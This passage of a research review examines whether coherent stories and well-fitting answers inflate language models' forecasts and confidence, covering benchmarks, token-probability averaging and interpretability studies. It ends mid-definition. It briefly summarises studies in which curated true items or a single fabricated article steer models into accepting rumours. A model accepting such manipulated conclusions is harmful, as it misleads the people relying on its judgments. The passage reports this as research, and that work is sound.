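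### Incoherence, tone and confidence in a story

A guaranteed profit shows that forecasts contradict one another, but not whether the model has become more confident in anything. Suppose a model gives these answers about the warehouse fire, each in a separate conversation:

| Added text | Arson | Not arson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% |
| The user's phone battery is at 70% | 36% | 74% |
| The user has a bad feeling about this fire | 40% | 60% |

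After the remark about the battery, the model's answers add up to 110%, so a bettor can profit, but the model is not much more confident than before that the cause was arson. The tone of the gloomy remark does make it more confident of arson, even though its answers still add up to 100% and a bettor can't profit.

If a coherent story raised a model's confidence, the model might answer 40% and 60% after reading uninformative details that fit together, but 30% and 70% after equally long details that don't. A Dutch-book test would find nothing wrong with either pair, because each adds up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's results show that irrelevant remarks can make forecasts incoherent, but they are not evidence that a coherent story raises confidence.

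### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure whether models favour good outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar subjects, without giving any statistics. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate prompt, the probability that the student does not pass. The researchers combine the two answers in a score called Skew:

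$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{good}) - (100 - P(\text{bad}))$$

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, all the models repeated it.

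However, the formula doesn't measure optimism. It simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% scores zero, and so does one that gives success 20% and failure 80%. In one response, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The formula counts this as pessimistic, with a Skew of −8, although the model rated passing as much more likely than not passing.

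A positive Skew means that a model gives high probabilities to whichever outcome the question names. In a pilot with five runs, GPT-5.4 gave good outcomes an average probability of 54.2% and bad ones 55.5%. It still counted as optimistic, although it rated failure slightly more likely than success. Skew is another measure of incoherence, because a bettor could make a guaranteed 5 cents from a model with a score of +10 by selling it half a ticket on each outcome.

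Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat versions developers made by training them further. The chat version's Skew was 5.6 to 16.2 points lower in all five Qwen pairs and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher in all four Llama pairs. Further training can therefore raise or lower the probabilities a model states for the same scenario. The language of the prompt mattered much less than the choice of model.

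### Did the added sentences carry information?

In another part of OptimismBench, the researchers added one sentence to a scenario. A positive sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and a negative one lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the positive and negative versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

The sentences added facts that any forecaster should take into account, so these shifts are less alarming than they would be if only the tone had changed. In one positive sentence, the student has already answered several practice questions correctly. In the story of a struggling startup, several customers have renewed their contracts in the positive version, and expenses have been growing almost as fast as revenue in the negative one.

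A rise from 50% to 64% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.8:1. By Bayes' rule, this is justified if students who go on to pass are about 1.8 times as likely to have answered the practice questions correctly as students who go on to fail. A fall from 50% to 42% is justified by a fact about 1.4 times as common among students who fail as among those who pass. Both ratios seem plausible, so the results don't show that the models overreacted.

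The researchers could have tested for tone by putting the same fact in cheerful and gloomy words. They could also have tested a neutral sentence, because any extra sentence might change the estimate a little. If a neutral sentence raised estimates by 3 points and the facts moved them by 11 points either way, estimates would rise by 14 points in one case and fall by 8 in the other, close to the shifts they found.

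### Combined events and stronger evidence

Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on new conjunction problems, with each claim in its own prompt. In English, violation rates ranged from 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% for Mistral Large.

This result counts against the hypothesis as it applies to detail in the claim. Most of the chatbots that failed conjunction tests in large numbers date from 2023 and 2024, whereas the newer models tested here seldom made the error. The evidence is limited because the test used only ten sets of items, so the difference between 0% and 10% is only one or two errors. The error rates also don't distinguish details that fit the story from details that don't.

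The same models did much worse when the evidence became stronger in steps. For example, a student's chance of passing should rise, or at least not fall, as the number of correct practice answers goes from 2 to 5 to 10 to 20. In English, the models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 27.8% to 33.3% of comparisons. Across ten languages, the rates for the three models with full results ranged from 26% to 47%, with the highest for Gemini in Japanese.

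A reversal rate near 30% is poor, since about half of the comparisons would be reversed if the estimates were unrelated to the evidence and never tied. Some reversals could be reasonable if the steps were close enough for careful readers to disagree about which evidence was stronger. The test shows that estimates often fail to follow small differences in evidence, but it doesn't show that they follow the story's coherence instead.

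### More news, higher forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied forecasting systems that search for news before they answer. The systems estimated the probability that real events would happen, and 15% of the events did. One system, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave an average probability of 33% without news and 49% with it. The news made the system slightly better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't, with AUROC rising from 0.707 to 0.722, but it raised forecasts that were already too high on average.

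As a control, Lu and Zhang also gave three such systems five extra balanced articles on the topic. Average forecasts rose by another 3 to 7 percentage points. This is closer to what the hypothesis predicts than the OptimismBench result is, because balanced articles shouldn't favour either outcome on average.

It is still weak evidence about story coherence. Lu and Zhang did not test equally long articles whose parts didn't fit together, and the models may treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it will happen. The forecasts also rose with the number of articles the search found, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five, but events with more coverage may really be more likely.

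A higher forecast can be less confident. One system's average forecast rose from 39% to 46% with the balanced articles, which is closer to 50% and so less certain.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that frontier models usually follow a single false news article that contradicts their forecast.

### Asking for a forecast in the form of a story

The model can also write the story itself. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of recent news. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model to act as a top forecaster, consider what could raise or lower the probability, and give a number. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters who are never wrong discuss the event. Earlier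 work had suggested that GPT-4 could predict award winners better inside a fictional scene.

Lu compared the forecasts using Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the scores on the main set of 334 questions, using the median of five forecasts for each:

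| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.195 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 |
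| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 | 0.305 |

The story prompt gave worse scores for 11 of the 12 models. On another 130 questions, it gave worse scores for 10, and the two exceptions were both Qwen models.

With the story prompt, the two Claude models became strongly underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, so their worse scores don't mean that the stories made them overconfident. Only the direct prompt asked for reasons on both sides, which may explain some of its advantage over the story prompt.

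Lu concludes that expert forecasters were still far better than the models, with a score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for o3. But o3's score is a mean, while the experts' appears to be the score on their median question, which a few bad misses would barely affect. A forecaster gets 0.0225 for giving 15% to an event that doesn't happen. The experts' mean score, which is the fair comparison, was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. On 41 of the additional questions it was 0.122, against 0.131 for o3-pro on all 130. These results don't show a clear difference between the experts and the best models, because they answered different sets of questions.

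### True items and unsupported conclusions

A story can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose one post says that the owner of a burned warehouse argued with an insurer, and another says that firefighters found a petrol can. A reader may conclude that the owner started the fire, although the two posts together don't establish that.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 models collections of true items about six real news events and asked whether the items supported a particular rumour. The items did not establish any of the 1,090 rumours tested, but twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Average acceptance was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight ones.

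Checking the answers helped little. Acceptance was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models, when the researchers took a majority vote among five runs of a model. It was between 57.7% and 69.5% when another model reviewed the original items and all five reports. The five runs had all read the same items, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Hu and colleagues also report that the models were often highly confident. For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model stated a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs. But the models gave this number for their own summary of events, before they had seen the rumour, so it doesn't measure their confidence in the rumour.

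Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing that a plausible story can take the place of evidence. The models accepted conclusions that fitted the items but didn't follow from them. But the items may have been real evidence for some rumours. An argument with an insurer makes arson by the owner somewhat more likely, and a model that answers only "true" or "false" can't express a small increase in probability. Some of the rumours were also unverified rather than known to be false.

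The study doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. Models' acceptance of conclusions depended on how the researchers combined the items, but the versions also differed in content. Longer collections did not consistently lead to more acceptance, so the amount of detail alone can't explain the results. In a separate test with invented facts, three models accepted 96 to 100% of the conclusions that the items established. Models may be more willing to accept supported conclusions than unsupported ones, but the materials differed too much for a direct comparison.

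Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not prevent the error and increased acceptance in both models that Hu and colleagues tested this way, although both were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the test covered only one event. More reasoning has helped on other tasks. Andrews describes work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens came closer to obeying the axioms of rational choice. Reasoning may help a model apply a rule to its own answers, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the evidence, and it may produce a plausible reason to assume that fact.

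Hu and colleagues had more success with a warning. Another model checked whether any single item directly established the claim, and if none did, the program warned the model judging the claim, which could also answer "uncertain". The share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the material. Much of this gain could come from general caution, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours and "uncertain" counted as correct for all of them. Answering "uncertain" every time would score 66%, while the four models with the warning scored 68 to 77% in the version with fictional names, where they did best.

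## How token probabilities respond to coherent text

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that a model computes for the next token, a step before it produces forecasts and verdicts like those in the last section. These probabilities depend on the text so far, so a token that fits a coherent story may get a high probability whether or not the story is true.

### Why fit raises token probability

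A language model learns by predicting text that people have written. At each position, training adjusts the model to make the token the writer used more probable. Writers tend to stay on their subject, so words related to the preceding text are usually a good guess. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, describe earlier work in which adding "airplane" before "I wanted to become a" made a model more likely to predict "pilot" than adding "table" did.

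They then tested whether relatedness can outweigh knowledge of what is possible, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". Only the explorer could conceivably issue a ticket, but brakes are more closely related to cars. On such pairs, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The effect of relatedness remained after they adjusted for how common the words are. In a separate family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised performance above chance.

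All of these were base models, trained only to predict text. The test measured their predictions, so they might still have answered correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a ticket. "Brake" fits only the topic, and the sentence describes an event that makes no sense, so the models were not responding to the coherence of the whole account.

### The probability of a longer text

The probability of a string of tokens is, as before, the product of the probabilities at each step. For a complete text, the model must also stop in the right place, which adds one more factor:

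$$P(\text{complete text}) = P(w_1, \ldots, w_T) \times P(\text{end} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_T)$$

Here w_1 to w_T are the tokens, and "end" is a special token that marks the end of the text. The first factor is that product. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines it as the prefix probability, the probability that a text *begins* with these tokens.

A longer string cannot have a higher prefix probability than its own beginning, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Every text that begins with the longer string also begins with the shorter one, just as every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If "The fire was arson" has a prefix probability of 0.001, and "by" follows it 20% of the time, then "The fire was arson by" has a prefix probability of 0.0002.

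This rule doesn't always hold for complete texts. Suppose 2% of answers begin with "It was", but only one in a thousand of those stops there. The complete text "It was" then has a probability of 0.00002. If "arson" follows "It was" 10% of the time, and half of those answers end there, the complete text "It was arson" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, which is 50 times higher. Anyone comparing a short claim with a longer one should therefore check whether the scores include the end token.

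### How an average can reverse the order

Taking the T-th root of the product, to compare texts of different lengths, is called length normalization, and the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026) is a recent example. The result looks like a probability, but as *MARS* (2024) notes, such scores don't form an actual probability distribution. They can also break the rule that a longer string is never more probable than its beginning:

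| String | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two tokens | 0.05, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All four tokens | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

In a four-token claim, the last two tokens lower the product of the token probabilities, but they raise the mean if they are easier to predict than the first two. For example, if the first two tokens represent "arson" and the last two represent "by the owner", averaging gives "arson by the owner" a higher score than "arson" alone.

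The longer string's higher average resembles the conjunction fallacy, but the model assigned that string a lower probability. The reversal comes from the researcher's decision to average the token probabilities. It would also occur if the extra tokens were easy to predict but added nothing to the story. A study that used geometric means to compare short and detailed claims could therefore report a conjunction fallacy that is absent from the model's probabilities.

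*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain five reasoning models were at each token. When a word takes several tokens, the later ones have higher certainty on average than the first, probably because the first token largely determines the word. Digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols also have higher certainty than ordinary words. An answer can therefore have higher average certainty because it contains longer words or more formatting.

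*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind. The study tested whether models choose the right verb form, using verbs whose singular takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the average score always favoured the two-token singular, even when the plural was correct.

Length can distort confidence scores for whole sentences. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate German into English. Longer translations looked more confident when the researchers averaged over tokens and less confident when they multiplied the token probabilities, although translation quality hardly changed with length. They corrected for this by fitting a straight line to the relation between score and length and subtracting it. On school maths problems, longer solutions were wrong more often,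 so they put back the part of the trend that matched accuracy.

### Likely falsehoods and unlikely truths

Even an exact text probability is the probability that someone writes the text, which can differ greatly from the probability that the text is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, separate the two formally. In simplified notation:

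$$P(\text{written}) = \sum_{s} P(s) \, P(\text{text} \mid s) \qquad\qquad P(\text{true}) = \sum_{s \,:\, \text{text is true in } s} P(s)$$

Each s is a state that a writer might believe the world to be in. Only the first sum includes how likely the writer is to produce the text in each state.

Suppose a warehouse burns down on one night in a thousand, and the local newspaper always knows what happened. If it burned, the paper prints "The warehouse burned down" with probability 0.9. If it didn't, the paper prints "The warehouse is still standing" with probability 0.0001. On a random night, the paper is about nine times as likely to print the first sentence as the second, even though the second is 999 times as likely to be true.

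Writers leave out what readers already know or assume. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the result as a reporting bias, in which text contains too few ordinary events and too many unusual ones. A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce this bias.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that the older model LLaMA-2-70B ranked "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The false statement that Paris is not in France was therefore more probable, as text, than the true statement that Paris is not in Japan. The strong association between "Paris" and "France" outweighed the word "not".

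For statements about cities and countries, the correlation between truth and the logarithm of the text's probability was +0.85. When the researchers inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation fell to −0.63. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlations were +0.95 and −0.89. More probable statements therefore tended to be true when plain and false when negated, so testing only one kind would give a misleading picture of how token probability relates to truth.

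*Shades of Zero* (2025) found that token probabilities broadly follow people's ratings of how likely events are. The match was weaker for events that people considered practically impossible. Most human ratings of these events were close to zero, but the models' probabilities varied a lot.

Wording affects text probability too. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as depending on both how likely someone is to express its message and how well the sentence is formed. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but a model may give it a lower probability than the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" because writers use "he" far more often than "Cordelia". To isolate one property, a researcher has to compare texts that are nearly the same in every other way. A test of coherence can keep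 the scored sentence identical and change only the text before it.

### Mary orders a cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used this design. They took 18 pairs of short stories from research on human reading and wrote seven more with help from Anthropic's Claude. The two stories in a pair have the same beginning and ending but a different passage in the middle. Both contain the same key sentence, which conflicts with the middle passage in only one version.

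In 15 pairs, the conflict concerns a character trait, as when Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. In the other 10, it concerns the setting, as when Tim is going to a formal restaurant and puts on old faded jeans.

The researchers measured the perplexity of the key sentence using six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, so a higher value means less predictable text. Length normalization can't cause a false result because the sentence has the same tokens in both versions.

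All six models had higher average perplexity when the sentence conflicted with the story. For Llama 3.1 70B, on the original stories about character traits, perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell from about 0.16 to 0.09. Perplexity alone separated coherent from incoherent stories with 69 to 88% accuracy, depending on the model.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the incoherent versions. Finally, they asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt:

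| Model | Probe accuracy after key sentence | Probe accuracy at end of story | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

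A probe that guessed would score 50%. The activations just after the conflict clearly differed between the two versions, but four of the six models rated the two versions less than a point apart. The models did not reliably do better when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3 8B sometimes reported conflicts that weren't there. In one story, it flagged as odd that a man who goes for walks also does other workouts.

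Part of this gap may come from how it was measured. The researchers chose where to apply the probes and measure perplexity, and trained the probes on labelled stories, while the models had to find the conflict without this help. A single conflict in an otherwise consistent story might also justify only a slightly lower rating. But that can't explain the result for Qwen2.5 7B, whose average ratings for stories with and without a conflict differed by only 0.02.

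The results suggest that token probabilities can follow coherence more closely than a model's explicit judgments do. Similarly, in the experiments on evidence, adding contradictions to a science passage barely changed GPT models' verbalized confidence. But the explicit judgments here were ratings of coherence, not confidence, and nobody asked the models that gave them how likely the events were.

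Assigning the key sentence a lower probability was also the right response to the conflicts. A vegetarian is less likely to order a cheeseburger, so the earlier passage is evidence against the key sentence and also fits poorly with it. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have responded to unexpectedness instead of incoherence. A test that separates coherence from evidence would need middle passages that differ in how well they fit the key sentence but not in how likely they make the event.

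### Settings and character traits

de Langis and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive to violated settings than to violated traits. They suggest that the models know from training what people wear to formal restaurants, but have to learn from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

The perplexity figures are weaker support for this than they appear, because the conflict raised perplexity by nearly the same proportion for settings and traits. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rose by 15.3 points for settings (from 16.0 to 31.3) and by 5.4 for traits, but it roughly doubled in both groups. The sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even without a conflict, so a similar proportional increase added more points. Across the six models, the conflict multiplied average perplexity by 1.5 to 2.1 for settings and by 1.5 to 2.2 for traits.

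The probes are better evidence because they generally separated the setting stories more accurately. However, the comparison uses only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other, and the stories may differ in other ways, such as how obvious the conflict is.

The paper also reports that human readers show no similar preference. People took an average of 1.97 seconds to read the key sentence in setting stories and 1.91 seconds in trait stories, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show how much each kind of conflict slowed readers down, which a comparison with the models would require.

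### Components that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that help it process stories. They scored texts from 1 to 5 for narrativity, the average of three ratings: how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid the story's world is. They then searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for components that were more active on texts with higher scores.

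The clearest results came from features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activations. In Llama, the search selected 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total. To find out what these features do, the researchers removed the features' contribution and ran the model again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features.

Removing the selected features made each model worse at predicting the next token, especially in stories. The correlation between a text's narrativity and the added prediction error was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with almost zero when features were removed at random. This is causal evidence that components associated with stories help determine token probabilities.

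The narrativity of the texts that the models wrote also fell, by about 1.5 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 for random removal. When the researchers removed only the features most closely linked to characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it wrote general advice on repairing bicycles.

One test had the models choose the sensible ending of a short English story. Removing the features lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than random removal did in Gemma, and by 6.4 points more in Llama. Removing them did not cause a similar loss on elementary science questions, so the damage was not general. The features help a model find a fitting ending, but the test doesn't measure whether they also make it overrate claims that fit.

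The results on truth and hallucination were mixed. On TruthfulQA, which offers a choice between true answers and popular misconceptions, removing the features improved accuracy by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama compared with random removal. On a test of whether a reply stays faithful to a supplied text, Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.0 points, and Llama's did not change significantly. On a second test of whether a source supports the text, neither model changed significantly.

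Liu, Joshi and colleagues point out that these tests compare only the probabilities of prepared answers. A model may assign a true answer a higher probability than before and still invent facts when it writes freely, so the results don't show that removing the features would reduce hallucination.

Narrativity also differs from coherence and truth, since an accurate witness report and a well-made lie can get the same narrativity score. Some of the selected features seem to respond to little more than punctuation. A closer test of the hypothesis would present the same evidence as a story and as a list, ask the model for the probability of one claim, and check whether removing the features lowers that probability only when the evidence is presented as a story.

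### When token confidence is evidence about an answer

Token confidence is most informative where a model chooses between rival answers, which for a short factual question is often the first word of the answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how concentrated the probabilities for that word were on a few options. Across three small models, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than verbalized confidence did (mean AUROC 0.820 against 0.700). Gabriel and Wang don't expect it to detect falsehoods that a model gives a high probability, or to work for long texts.

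A fixed list of answers has a similar advantage, because the researcher can compare every option directly. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, scored only the tokens at which the permitted labels differ. If the only permitted labels were "very positive" and "very negative", for example, this method would score the token after "very" but not "very" itself. Skipping the tokens that the label list forces worked about as well as scoring the full labels, which suggests that those tokens carried little information about the answer.

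In longer answers, averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the tokens that matter. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence blaming the warehouse fire on an electrical fault. It gives "electrical" a probability of 0.4, and the other nine tokens, which describe the old wiring and the time of night, 0.9 each. The geometric mean is 0.83, although the only token that distinguishes this cause from others had a probability of 0.4. The 0.4 may itself understate the model's probability for an electrical fault, because the model divides that probability among different wordings of the same answer, including ones that begin with "wiring" or "faulty".

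Zhou and colleagues measured a related weakness in long answers to maths and science questions. Their best average certainty score was fairly good at identifying which questions a model tends to get right, ordering pairs of questions correctly 74.0% of the time. It was much worse at telling right from wrong answers to the *same* question, with an AUROC of 0.615. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer raised this to only 0.633. High certainty may therefore mean that a question is easy for the model, but give little reason to trust one answer over another.

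Token confidence is least useful when the prompt already contains the answer. In the experiments on evidence, adding wrong worked solutions to the prompt sharply raised GPT-3.5's token confidence on maths problems while its accuracy fell. A model can easily predict an answer that is already in the prompt, whether or not it is right. A user can check for this by replacing the answer in the added text with an equally plausible wrong one. If token confidence in the new answer rises just as much, the rise reflects how well the answer fits the prompt and is not further evidence that the answer is right.

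## What a model's stated confidence is computed from

Replacing an answer with an equally plausible wrong one is also a good test of verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran this test on five open-weight chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with four question sets. Their prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. They filled in the guess themselves, where the model's answer would go, and let the model write only the probability.

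### Ratings of supplied answers

Right answers got an average of only 0.056 more confidence than wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher one in 22%. Other comparisons gave these average differences:

| Answers compared | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|
| Right answer minus a wrong option listed by the benchmark | +0.083 |
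| Main form of a right answer minus another accepted form | +0.114 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Right answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

When the researchers supplied the answer to an unrelated question, the models' average confidence was 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers and 0.821 for right ones. The unrelated answers were mostly paired with easier questions, which the models could often answer correctly, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, the ratings clearly depended much more on whether an answer fit the question than on whether it was true.

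The models gave both right answers and plausible wrong ones about 80% confidence, which is too high, because a model that can't tell two rival answers apart should give each at most 50%. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model gives 90% confidence to each of two birth years for the same person. The small gap between the ratings is not itself an error. The models' accuracy on the questions with a plausible wrong answer was only 23.6%, and a model that doesn't know an answer has no basis for rating the right one higher.

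Confidence also depended on how an answer was worded, which is harder to justify. One of the question sets lists several accepted forms of each answer, as a quiz might accept both "the Netherlands" and "Holland". Confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both are correct. The main form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time and the alternative 18%, so the models may have been rating how familiar the wording was. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form, confidence was 0.019 lower for right answers than for plausible wrong ones.

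Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, compared a model's confidence ratings across up to 30 of its own answers to the same question. In both models they tested, the probabilities of the possible ratings changed little from one answer to another. They conclude that verbalized confidence is nearly independent of the answer. That is too strong as a general claim, because confidence fell so far for unrelated answers in the other experiment. A model's own answers to one question are usually all plausible, and some may be the same answer in different words.

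Their training experiment used pairs of right and wrong answers to trivia questions and rewarded models for giving the right one a higher confidence rating. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia, and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark not used in training. A few thousand trivia questions can't have taught the model much about the exam subjects, so it probably already had information about correctness that its ratings hardly reflected.

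### The same answers after a different prompt

Token confidence also depends on the prompt used to measure it. Kim and Kang computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities for the same answers after two prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. The choice of prompt also changed how well the scores ranked the answers, mostly because of the instruction to give a short guess. A chat model would probably answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even if it is right.

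This change can reverse a comparison between the two kinds of confidence, even when the answers are the same. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt, compared with 0.702 for verbalized confidence. The choice of prompt mattered much less when the models picked a letter from a list of options.

Verbalized confidence isn't simply a report of these probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that in small models it was 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence for the same answers, and that it was least reliable when accuracy was low and the model's probability was spread over many possible first tokens. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. Asking a model to report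 its internal probabilities isn't enough to make its stated confidence follow them.

### A signal just after the answer

Researchers have examined models' activations to find out what stated confidence is computed from. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the token's activations, a long list of numbers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

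Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested when a model forms its confidence. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate its confidence. The model might compute a rating only after processing the instructions, using the earlier question and answer, or it might form a judgment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later. A confidence signal at the line break would support the second account, because the model hasn't processed the instructions at that point.

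They found such a signal by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations. The pattern was the average difference between the activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25 of about 60. At the colon just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer. The signal therefore seems to form at the end of the answer and reach where the model writes its rating some layers later.

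In another test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, and confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, brought back part of the lost confidence.

To check whether the line break held only a copy of the answer, they also moved its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, even though the words in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had less effect. This is good evidence that the line break carries information about confidence and not just content.

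Finally, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, they blocked some tokens from drawing on others. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. So the model mostly doesn't draw directly on the answer when it writes the rating. The line break is probably one of several routes by which the signal reaches the rating, since most ratings stayed the same under either block. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the signal had already spread to the instructions.

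### Is the signal a judgment of fit?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the question and answer fit together. Their main evidence is that six measures of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The signal therefore contains information beyond how probable the answer's tokens were.

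The other 28 points could reflect a careful check of the answer, or how familiar the topic is or how common the wording is. The extra content did not make the ratings more accurate. Verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability. The interventions show where and when the signal forms, but they don't identify which features of the answer produce it.

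The main pattern held in Qwen 2.5 7B and on maths and exam questions, and it largely held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. The trivia answers were a few tokens long, so these experiments show how a model rates a name or a date rather than an account of events.

### Components that raise the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make a model give high confidence ratings to wrong answers. They had a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

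The researchers needed a measure that could detect small changes even when the written number stayed the same. They used the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. An increase of 1 in the difference between two logits makes the first token about 2.7 times as probable relative to the second. Their measure, the target set logit difference (TSLD), is the average logit for six high ratings minus the average for six low ones:

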